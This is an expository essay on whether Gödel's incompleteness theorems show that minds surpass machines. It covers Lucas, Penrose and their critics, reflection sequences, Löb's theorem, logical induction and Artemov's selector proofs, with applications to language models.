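The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. His argument goes as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
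2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a sentence G that the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that this machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

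An obvious reply is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this creates a second machine with its own Gödel sentence, and that adding that sentence creates a third, and so on. Alan Turing had already objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, and that people make mistakes too. Lucas replied that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He compared the argument to a game in which the mechanist moves first by presenting a specific machine, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do.

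Lucas also drew a conclusion about self-reflection, since G is about the machine's own processes. He thought that a machine could "consider" its performance but could not take it into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a new part. He thought a conscious mind could criticise its own performance without any extra part.

A machine can take its own performance into account without becoming a different machine. Suppose a program adds two numbers, checks the total by subtraction and corrects it if the check fails. It is the same program afterwards, because checking and correcting were among its operations from the start. A language model that corrects a line in its chain of thought also keeps the same parameters. Gödel's theorem implies only that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, however much of this checking it does.

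Adding G as an axiom changes the formal system, but a person who learns that G is true has changed too. Lucas thought the person remains the same because a conscious being is a unity that we can't really divide into parts. That may be a reasonable view of consciousness, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, and Lucas accepted that at this point his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis".

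Lucas's conclusion also depends on a narrow sense of "machine". He allowed that people might one day build something so complex that nobody could predict its behaviour from its parts, even in principle, but he would have called it a mind that people had created, not a machine. His argument therefore doesn't exclude artificial minds in general. It would apply to programs on ordinary computers, including language models, since he allowed for machines that choose randomly between permitted steps.

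### Who knows that the system is consistent?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Gödel's proof shows that if T is consistent, then G is true, but T can prove this conditional too. A person therefore has an advantage over T only if they know that T is consistent. Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection when Lucas first put the argument to him.

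Lucas replies that people can know such things. Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, is consistent. He used transfinite induction, a principle that extends step-by-step reasoning beyond the ordinary whole numbers and is not available in Peano arithmetic in the form he needed. But a computer can run a stronger formal system that includes this principle, reproduce Gentzen's proof, and conclude that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true. The advantage over Peano arithmetic therefore comes from the extra principle, which both people and machines can use.

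To refute mechanism, a person would have to know that a system containing all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that we can argue for the consistency of Peano arithmetic by reasoning outside it, but it isn't clear that we can do this for a system that contains all of our own reasoning.

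Lucas's main answer is to put the mechanist's machine through two tests. He first asks the mechanist whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for its consistency, the machine fails, because an inconsistent machine could prove that 2 and 2 make 5 and would be no model of a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for its consistency, Lucas knows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The machine then fails the second test because it can't prove that sentence.

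But a machine can be consistent even if nobody can vouch for its consistency. A mechanist could honestly answer, "It probably is, but I can't prove it." If the mechanist's word is enough for Lucas, it should be enough for the machine. If the machine is given the premise "T is consistent", it can combine this with "if T is consistent, then G" to conclude G. Lucas would say that the premise has turned it into a different machine. But he has received the same information, and it seems arbitrary to say that only the machine has changed.

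Putnam also suggested that people may be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. From "it is raining" we can infer "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese". If we have also proved "it is not raining", it follows that the Moon is made of cheese. Lucas pointed out that people don't assert just anything. Their contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them.

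That is a fair description of how people usually reason, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are consistent. A contradiction can stay hidden for a long time if nobody combines the beliefs that produce it. Lucas's own example is naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. An inconsistent machine also wouldn't have to assert every statement if it used a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't prove everything.

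Lucas considered some machines that handle contradictions more carefully. Hartley Rogers proposed one that would provisionally accept unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that it might accept the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but leads to no contradiction. Another machine would reject whichever had the longer proof if it proved both a statement and its negation. Lucas thought this was irrational because the machine would use a rule of inference only when the result was convenient, whereas a reasonable person would give up the faulty rule altogether.

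This is close to what self-critical understanding requires, since the person revises the standard as well as the answer. But a person determined to remove contradictions may still miss some. Lucas also argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we must, the assumption could be false, and a machine could be built to make it too.

For language models, it is also unclear which statements should count as theorems. A chatbot can give contradictory answers to the same question, so the set of everything it might write is not a consistent system. Gödel's theorem also doesn't stop it from writing G. A program that prints every possible string of symbols will eventually print both G and its negation without having proved either. To apply Gödel's theorem to a model, we would first have to separate the statements it proves from everything else it writes.

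### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas a year later in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). Whiteley doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter, but was not defending mechanism. The reply is remembered for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction.

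By the reasoning in step 4, other people can do something that Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that he has a different kind of mind from theirs. The sentence is a problem for Lucas only because it is about him, and a similar sentence about Whiteley would be a problem for Whiteley. The example shows that an outsider can see a truth that the subject can't assert, even when the two have the same abilities. It doesn't prove that human reasoning has a Gödel sentence, because "assert" is much vaguer than "prove".

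### Which machine are you?

We need to know a machine's axioms and rules to write down its Gödel sentence. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that if a person is a machine, the machine may be too complicated for people to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas's argument would then leave two possibilities. Either no formal system captures all human arithmetic, or one does but no human can understand its specification.

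Lucas replies that he wouldn't have to find the sentence alone. The philosopher Michael Dummett had pointed out that all the world's mathematicians could help him, and Lucas adds that computers could too. He also thinks the mechanist has to name a machine. "I must be a particular definite machine", he writes, and it must be possible in principle to know which one.

The first half of that reply is right, but the second doesn't follow. A mechanist claims that some machine matches a person's reasoning, which could be true even if nobody ever identifies the machine. So Lucas could be a machine that nobody has identified, even if he can win the game against every machine he is shown.

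Having the specification might not be enough either. The developers of a language model have all its parameters, but they can't tell from them which arithmetical statements it will get right. If someone gave Lucas a similar list of numbers and told him it described his own mind, he would still have to find out whether the system was consistent. Help from other mathematicians wouldn't obviously solve this, because the group as a whole might also be a machine, with a Gödel sentence it can't prove.

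### "I know that I am sound"

The physicist Roger Penrose developed a different version in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Nobody has to inspect a machine to find out whether it is consistent, because the argument begins from the thinker's confidence in their own reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives these steps:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
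2. I know that I am sound. So, if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F".
3. A sound system is consistent, so I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures whatever I can work out from the statement that I am F. F′ can therefore prove the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

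A contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which. Penrose rejects the assumption that he is F. In 1995 Chalmers argued that the false assumption is "I know that I am sound", because it leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the thinker is a machine.

Suppose Anna is certain that everything she believes is true. Let B be the sentence "Anna does not believe B". She reasons that if she believed B, it would be true, and so she wouldn't believe it. She concludes that she doesn't believe B. But that is B itself, so she now believes B and has contradicted herself. This argument doesn't assume that Anna is a computer. Löb's theorem makes a related difficulty precise for formal systems.

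Anna could avoid the problem by admitting that some of her beliefs may be false, as most people do. Mathematicians have good reason to admit it too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof contained a mistake that nobody noticed until Percy Heawood found it in 1890. Drew McDermott, one of Penrose's critics, used this case to question whether mathematicians are sound.

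Penrose replied that such errors are correctable and don't count. His argument depends on a smaller set of statements that mathematicians regard as unassailably true, and he thinks this set is sound. McDermott found the word "unassailable" too vague. Another critic, McCullough, pointed out that the argument requires both that these statements be sound and that their soundness itself be unassailable.

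This additional requirement leads to Anna's problem again. Let B now be the sentence "Anna does not unassailably believe B", and suppose that she finds it unassailable that all her unassailable beliefs are true. The same reasoning leads to the same contradiction, in steps at least as simple as those of Gödel's proof. Penrose could say that these steps are not unassailable, but he would then have to explain why the steps of his own argument are unassailable.

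Krajewski (2007) offers a general proof that every variant of the Lucas and Penrose arguments leads to a vicious circle, an inconsistency or the acceptance of something false. He aims the charge of inconsistency at Lucas, who assumes his own consistency, and the charge of accepting something false at Penrose, who assumes his own soundness.

Penrose also concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers replied that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness than why a computation should. Even if Penrose were right, someone might build a device that used the same physics, so his argument would rule out understanding in computers but not in every artificial system.

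### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose about what his theorem proves. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both. These problems are diophantine, meaning they concern whole-number solutions to equations. An easy example is x² − 2y² = 1, which has the solution x = 3 and y = 2.

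One of the two must hold. If a mathematician with unlimited time and paper could prove exactly what some sound machine T can prove, then the mathematician couldn't prove T's Gödel sentence, which is true but which T can't prove. So either there is some problem the mathematician can't solve, or no such machine exists.

Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the second possibility and so believed that the mind surpasses machines. Krajewski cites Gödel's remark that the theorem doesn't exclude a robot with the same mathematical abilities as people. These reports don't conflict, because Gödel could have believed that human reason can solve every such problem while recognising that his theorem doesn't prove it.

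A mechanist can accept the second possibility. It would not be very surprising if creatures with finite brains could never solve some equations. In that case, people, like machines, would be unable to prove that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Either people don't understand themselves, then, or understanding oneself doesn't require such a proof. The latter is more plausible, since we accept that people notice flaws in their own arguments without first asking them for a proof of consistency.

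### Rules that describe rules

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), an unreviewed draft, makes a broader claim than Lucas did. It argues that no finite system of rules can produce the theorem that the system itself has limits, although it could follow the theorem if someone supplied it. According to the draft, when an AI system writes that it has limitations, the statement came from people and the system did not derive it.

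The draft illustrates this with two rules for rewriting sums, in which s(x) means the number after x:

- 0 + x → x
- s(x) + y → s(x + y)

To add 1 and 1, we start with s(0) + s(0). The second rule turns this into s(0 + s(0)), and the first turns that into s(s(0)), which is 2. If we add two new symbols, a and b, that appear in neither rule, then neither rule applies to a + b, because a is not 0 and doesn't have the form s(x). The rules therefore can't turn a + b into b + a, although the two are equal for all numbers. Buono argues that the system can't express this fact about itself, because its rules act only on expressions and not on the rules.

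That is true of these two rules, but they are far too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply to them. The draft accepts that its main theorem needs a system that can encode its own statements and rules as numbers. In such a system, rules do act on descriptions of rules. The draft also explains that Gödel numbering lets a system treat its own propositions as data, which undercuts its claim that the system can't inspect its rules.

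A later version of the argument doesn't need the new symbols. Its claim is that a system can't discover that none of its rules apply to some expression, because it would have to list the rules, collect the symbols they apply to and notice that one is missing. But these steps are a short calculation on a finite list, and any system with enough arithmetic can represent the calculation and prove its result. The missing symbol also needn't be a blind spot. In the example above, both rules apply only to sums, so neither can rewrite 0, but 0 needs no rewriting because it is already a finished answer.

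The draft also treats derivability as decidable, which means that a program could always determine whether a statement has a derivation. It argues that a program can list all the derivations. Such a program will eventually find a statement's derivation if there is one, but if there is none, it may search forever without establishing that. No program can decide derivability for every statement of a consistent system with enough arithmetic. Gödel's proof doesn't need such a program, because it relies only on checking whether a given list of statements is a proof.

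Without these errors, the argument is largely Gödel's theorem, which contradicts the draft's main claim. A system T with enough arithmetic proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", so T can derive a precise statement of a limit on itself from its own axioms. If T is consistent, though, it can't prove that it is consistent.

An appendix applies the argument to language models, treating a model that always picks the most probable token as a huge table that maps each text to the next token. Buono concedes that practical models probably don't meet the theorem's conditions, and that people share the limit if they are finite systems too. The appendix therefore turns to a model combined with a program that checks its proofs. If the checker accepts only proofs in a consistent system T, the model can never get it to accept a proof of G. But a brilliant mathematician in the model's place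 couldn't either, so the limit comes from the checker and isn't evidence about the model's understanding.

### A program that asks about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove the narrower result that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. The system they consider either answers a question or abstains. In their terms, it is accurate if it never gives a false answer, and trusted if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

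Their main example is about whether programs stop. Call a program well-behaved if it eventually stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that takes a program and replies "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", and suppose for now that A always replies and never chooses at random. The researchers construct a program, Gödel_program, that asks A about itself:

1. Ask A whether Gödel_program is well-behaved.
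2. If A replies "well-behaved", run for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

| A's reply | What the program does | Is the reply correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Runs for ever | No |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | No |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A makes no claim |

If A is accurate, it must reply "don't know", and the program then stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved. A can't give that answer, because the answer would then be false. So people who trust A can solve a problem that A can't, which means A lacks human-level reasoning as the researchers define it.

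A more elaborate program covers systems that choose at random or sometimes fail to reply. Its input is a program P and a record of A's calculations about P. It first checks that A could have produced the record. If so, and if the record ends with A calling P well-behaved, the new program runs P on the same input and returns the output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, P stops whenever A has called it well-behaved, so the new program always stops.

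Suppose A had some chance of calling this new program well-behaved. Then there would be a possible record of A doing so. If the program were given a copy of itself and that record, its output would have to equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So an accurate A has no chance of giving the right answer, however often someone asks.

The result also applies to questions with a time limit. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program will still be running after a billion steps. It stops if A outputs yes and otherwise runs forever. If A output yes after a thousand steps, the program would stop soon afterwards and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore give no answer or compute for nearly a billion steps, but a person who trusts A to be accurate can tell from this short argument that the program will still be running then.

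Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning goes beyond every machine. Their proof depends on people trusting A, which here means only assuming that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, people who trust it may "prove" that the program stops when it doesn't. A could also prove that if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved. As in Lucas's argument, people get further than the system only by accepting a premise about its reliability.

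The theorem also restricts A's replies more than its understanding. Nothing in the definitions prevents A from working through the table, realising that it has to abstain, and even working out that the program will therefore stop. It can't give this as its official reply, because the program would then run for ever. A person would be in the same position if a program asked her whether it will stop and ran for ever if she said yes. She couldn't correctly say yes, even if she understood her situation perfectly.

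Current language models make false claims, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers also prove a version for systems that give probabilities and always reply, even if only to say "don't know". Each probability the system states must be within 0.25 of the true one. For any such system, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but for which the system always answers "don't know". Staying within 0.25 is a weaker requirement than never being wrong, but it has to hold for every program, and chatbots that are confidently wrong about some programs don't meet it. A developer who did build a system that met it could accept "don't know" as the answer for these unusual programs, and the system could still find faults in its answers to other questions.

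## Can a fixed set of rules keep revising its own standards?

Someone who follows Gödel's proof can accept a system T, judge that everything it proves is true, add that judgement to T as a new axiom, and then repeat this with the enlarged system. A sceptic about machines may say that this is what revising one's standards means, and that no fixed set of rules could keep doing it. Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman worked out what the process can achieve.

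### Adding trust step by step

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. To express trust in T₀, we add the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A, and call the new system T₁. Logicians call these axioms reflection principles. When A is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to the claim that T₀ is consistent. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) points out that a consistent system of this kind can't prove even this weakest case for itself, so T₁ is stronger than T₀. Repeating the step gives T₂, T₃ and so on.

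We can then combine the axioms of all these systems into one system, T<sub>ω</sub>, and continue with T<sub>ω+1</sub>. The labels are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and ω is the first ordinal after all the finite ones. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether every problem has a solution somewhere in a sequence like this.

A difficulty appears at T<sub>ω</sub>. To state in arithmetic that T<sub>ω</sub> is consistent, we need a formula that picks out its axioms. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, explains that even for T₀ there are infinitely many such formulas, and that at ω it is no longer obvious which to use. The choice matters a great deal, as a simplified version of Turing's method shows. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. Suppose we describe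 the axioms at stage ω like this:

- Include every axiom of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.
- Also include "0 = 1" if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the second line adds nothing, and this is just an unusual description of T<sub>ω</sub>. The next system has an axiom that the system described here is consistent. An exception to the conjecture would have put "0 = 1" among the described system's axioms and made it inconsistent, so the consistency axiom implies that there is no exception. The next system therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines, but only someone who already knew that the conjecture was true could know that the description was harmless.

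Turing proved that this works for every true statement that all numbers have some property, provided a program can check whether any given number has it. For each such statement, some description of the sequence leads to a proof at stage ω + 1. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger report in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that Turing expected the same for all true statements of arithmetic, and that Feferman refuted this in 1962. But Feferman also showed that all true statements of arithmetic can be proved this way with a stronger reflection principle, which covers statements about all numbers at once: "for every n, if T proves that n has property F, then n has F".

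The sequences don't have to be very long. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that length ω + 1 is enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", and ω² + 1 if the statement has five such alternating parts. They regard the existence of such limits as a negative result, because it means the length of a sequence doesn't measure how hard a statement is to prove. As in the Goldbach example, the proof depends largely on how the sequence is described.

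No single description can lead to all the truths of arithmetic. A program could list everything provable along the sequence it describes, so the whole sequence would amount to one formal system, and Gödel's theorem would apply to it. For the same reason, no program can reliably choose a suitable description for each true statement. Feferman showed that there are infinite paths through the descriptions along which every truth of arithmetic eventually becomes provable. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that these paths can't be defined even by a class of formulas that can define far more than programs can compute. It also reports that Feferman stressed how little bearing the paths have on what we can know.

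The sceptic is therefore right that a program can't always find the right path. But to separate minds from machines, the sceptic must also show that some person can. Someone given the Goldbach description and asked whether it is safe is in the same position as the program, because both have to find out whether the conjecture is true. People can easily go from T to T plus a statement of trust in T, but so can a program.

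### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a consistent system can't, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. Let T be a system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply, and let A be any sentence. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Pakhomov and colleagues note that this is close to a restatement of Gödel's second theorem. If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then the system formed by adding "not A" to T as an axiom can prove that T does not prove A. The new system can therefore prove its own consistency, because adding "not A" to T produces a contradiction only if T proves A. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. So adding "not A" to T leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves A.

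A consistent T can therefore prove "if T proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it proves anyway. It can't prove this for every A, because one case is "0 = 1", which a consistent T doesn't prove. Suppose a program rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will assert nothing false. If the new version asserts whatever follows from the same axioms, a consistent program will never make the change, even if its only effect would be to make the program faster.

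But the program can endorse any particular proof. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing that T proves every sentence of the form "if number n encodes a T-proof of A, then A". T can check by calculation whether n encodes such a proof. If it does, T can use that proof to establish A. If it doesn't, the "if" part is false, so the whole sentence is true. T can therefore check its proofs one at a time, and Löb's theorem only prevents it from endorsing all of them in advance.

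### What random choices add

The systems described so far follow their rules without randomness, whereas a language model samples its tokens. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* that randomness doesn't let a machine escape the limits on formal systems, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. If a machine using such randomness has some chance of listing exactly a certain set, a machine without randomness can list that set too.

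For example, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and prints sentences. A program can list, without tossing a coin, every sentence that the machine prints with a probability above one half. It runs the machine on every possible series of one toss, then of two, and so on. After three tosses there are eight equally likely series. If the machine has printed a sentence in five of them, that sentence has a probability of at least 5/8, so the program adds it to the list. Any sentence with a probability above one half will eventually pass this test.

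A language model computes its probabilities from its parameters and the text so far, so the theorem applies to it. Sampling can still help a model find a proof sooner by letting it try several approaches. The theorem doesn't cover a system that keeps receiving information from outside. A model that receives new experimental results, or a mathematician's advice on which axioms to trust, could list truths that its original program would never have produced.

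Sampling also makes it harder to say what a model's "theory" is. The softmax formula never gives a probability of zero, so every token has some chance of appearing next. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10<sup>−120</sup>, which is still above zero. The sentence's negation also has a probability above zero. In exact mathematics, then, the set of everything a model can output contains every sentence and its negation, so it isn't a consistent theory. In practice the set can be smaller, because programs often exclude very unlikely tokens and computers round tiny numbers to zero.

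Counting only the likely answers doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model answers "yes" to A 60% of the time, "yes" to "if A, then B" 60% of the time, and "no" to B 60% of the time. Its usual answers contradict one another. But it isn't irrational to think that each of these answers is probably right, as long as one doesn't treat them all as certain. This is a reason to describe such a system by its degrees of belief instead of a list of theorems.

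### Beliefs that fall short of certainty

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself very accurately without contradiction. Let P(A) be the probability the system gives to sentence A. They required that whenever P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does:

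if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

The obvious threat to consistency is a sentence like the one behind Gödel's proof. Let S be "P(S) is less than 0.5". If P(S) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(S) was between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain that S was true, so P(S) would have to be 1, not 0.3. If P(S) were 0.7, the system would be certain that S was false, so P(S) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. At 0.5, the system is certain that P(S) lies within any range around 0.5, however narrow, but not that P(S) is exactly 0.5. It therefore can't work out whether S is true, and there is no contradiction.

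Christiano and colleagues proved only that such probabilities exist. No program can compute them, because they already give every theorem a probability of 1 and its negation 0. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method that a computer could run, though far too slowly to be practical. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The method simulates a growing collection of trading programs, each with its own way of identifying prices that are too high or too low. It sets the prices so that no efficient trader's winnings can grow without limit while it risks only a limited amount. The prices improve as the method receives more theorems and has more time to calculate.

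A logical inductor, as such a system is called, can also trust its own future beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence, on the condition that it will later consider the sentence more than 95% likely, is at least 95%, even if it currently considers the sentence unlikely. Roughly speaking, it expects its beliefs to change only for good reasons. Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from having this kind of trust in its own proofs.

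The inductor's trust in its future probabilities has to allow for slight imprecision in their values. Let S now be the sentence "my future probability for S will be less than 0.5". If the inductor supposes that this future probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives S a very low probability, because S would then be false. If it supposes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives S a probability of about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if the inductor knew its later probabilities exactly, it could judge such sentences more accurately than its later self, so it shouldn't defer to its later self in every detail.

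None of this contradicts Gödel, since a logical inductor that learns only from the theorems of Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But logical induction gives a fairly good answer to whether fixed rules can revise standards. The traders are like competing standards of judgement, and those that keep losing have less and less influence on the prices. The inductor can therefore come to price sentences in ways that nobody specified, even though the procedure for running the market never changes. The sceptic can reply that the inductor can never revise its ultimate standard, which is that no efficient trader should be able to exploit the market.

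Language models aren't logical inductors, and nothing guarantees that their probabilities fit together in this way. Training comes a little closer because it changes how a network predicts the next token, but the measure of error stays the same.

### Proving consistency one case at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that the limits on formal systems are much weaker than people suppose. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. Gödel's theorem is about a single sentence, Con, which states that no number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". Artemov instead represents the consistency of Peano arithmetic by an infinite list of sentences:

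- 0 does not encode a proof of "0 = 1".
- 1 does not encode a proof of "0 = 1".
- 2 does not encode a proof of "0 = 1", and so on.

He proves the whole list with what he calls a selector proof. This consists of a program that takes a number n and produces a proof of the nth sentence, together with a single proof in Peano arithmetic that the program always succeeds.

The program first works out how complicated the formulas encoded by n are. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity. The program uses such a definition to show that all the axioms in the derivation are true and that each step preserves truth. Since "0 = 1" is false, the derivation can't end with it. A longer derivation may need a definition that covers more complicated sentences, so no single definition works for every derivation.

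*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends this to ZF, a standard system of set theory. Grobner's program collects the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and proves them consistent. Grobner concludes that Gödel's theorem allows one procedure that handles every case but rules out a proof of the single sentence Con.

Logicians generally accept that selector proofs exist, but they disagree about whether a selector proof is a proof of consistency. Artemov's main reason for rejecting Con is that some structures satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In some of these structures, an extra number counts as encoding a proof of "0 = 1", even though no real proof corresponds to it. Artemov therefore says that Con is stronger than consistency.

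But when we read Con as a statement about ordinary numbers, it means that there is no proof of a contradiction. The extra numbers affect every statement about all numbers, including Goldbach's conjecture, and mathematicians don't usually conclude that the conjecture should be replaced by an infinite list of claims, one for each number. Also, getting from "for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that n is not a proof of a contradiction" to "no n is a proof of a contradiction" requires us to assume that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general.

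Another objection is that selector proofs are too easy to find. A program can check whether n encodes a proof of "0 = 1". If n doesn't, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, the program can derive any statement from the contradiction, including that n does not encode such a proof. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck used this kind of reasoning in 2019 to show that a weak system of arithmetic proves the same thing about Peano arithmetic with "0 = 1" added as an axiom, which is plainly inconsistent.

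In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had analysed a technical notion that Artemov himself had rejected. In a second message with the same title, Heck (2019) answered that Artemov's proof was simply an informal version of a proof of that notion. Artemov now requires a selector to come from a real mathematical argument for consistency, which excludes the trick. This requirement is informal, but he reasonably points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement that Con expresses consistency, because some contrived versions of Con are provable.

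Gadsby's results clarify how much a selector proof establishes. A system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this condition is trivial, so T always has a selector proof of its own consistency. But Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that Peano arithmetic with Con added is consistent. Gadsby doesn't take a side on Artemov's interpretation.

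*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), a survey, credits Artemov with partly vindicating David Hilbert's programme of proving mathematics consistent by elementary means. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), Timothy Chow thought this kind of result had long been known, and he had been unconvinced by an earlier argument for the same conclusion. So the reading has some support but is far from generally accepted.

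Artemov also says that his result undercuts the argument of Lucas and Penrose and removes a barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result shows that a system can explain, for any derivation it is given, why that derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. But Artemov also shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, so a machine that uses them can't prove anything it couldn't prove before. The machine could also find out whether a derivation ends in "0 = 1" by reading the last line. The argument of Lucas and Penrose has more serious problems, such as the assumption that people know their own reasoning to be consistent.

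### Rules for applying rules

Some arguments against machines that revise their standards don't depend on Gödel. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but asks why he has to accept the conclusion. To adapt the example, he accepts that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, but not that Tom is a mammal. Achilles offers a rule: if those premises are true, then Tom is a mammal. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise and asks again why he has to accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs another rule, and so on without end.

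Ludwig Wittgenstein later made a similar point about following any rule. If applying a rule always required another rule, we could never begin. A sceptic can likewise argue that if a machine judges its answers by one standard, and that standard by another, it must eventually apply a standard without judging it.

The usual reply to Carroll is that drawing a conclusion is something we do, not another premise we accept. A computer's processor doesn't need an instruction to carry out instructions, because its circuits are built to carry them out. People also eventually apply a rule without relying on a further rule, so the regress doesn't distinguish them from machines.

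The same standard also need not go unexamined forever. If a model checks its solutions to √(x + 2) = x against the squared equation, substituting them into the original exposes the faulty check. Exact algebra might later show that substitution with rounded decimals sometimes rejects a correct solution. The methods can correct one another, though not all at once. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others. A program that can edit its own checks could revise them in the same way. Perhaps only the processor's basic operations would never change, and they restrict the program's standards about as much as the chemistry of neurons restricts ours.

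Saul Kripke's 1982 discussion of Wittgenstein raises a harder problem. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 otherwise. If they now say that 68 + 57 is 125, what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5? We can't appeal to what they are disposed to answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The same problem arises for a network, since its parameters produce its errors as well as its correct answers. If training gives a network's states functions, as Mollo and Millière think, that may explain why some outputs count as errors. There is no generally accepted solution for people either.

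### Relevance and complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that fixed rules can't capture how people tell what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age and past results. But it could also matter that the horse is allergic to a plant near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer can add rules for these cases, but then needs more rules to determine when they apply. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and practical skills, so some things simply strike them as important.

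This was a very good criticism of the AI of the time, which relied mostly on facts and rules written by programmers. It applies less directly to neural networks, which learn what matters from examples. A language model that reads about the jockey's quarrel can take it into account even though nobody wrote a rule about quarrels. Dreyfus later accepted that networks avoid some of the problems with explicit rules, but he doubted that networks without human-like bodies and needs would generalise as people do.

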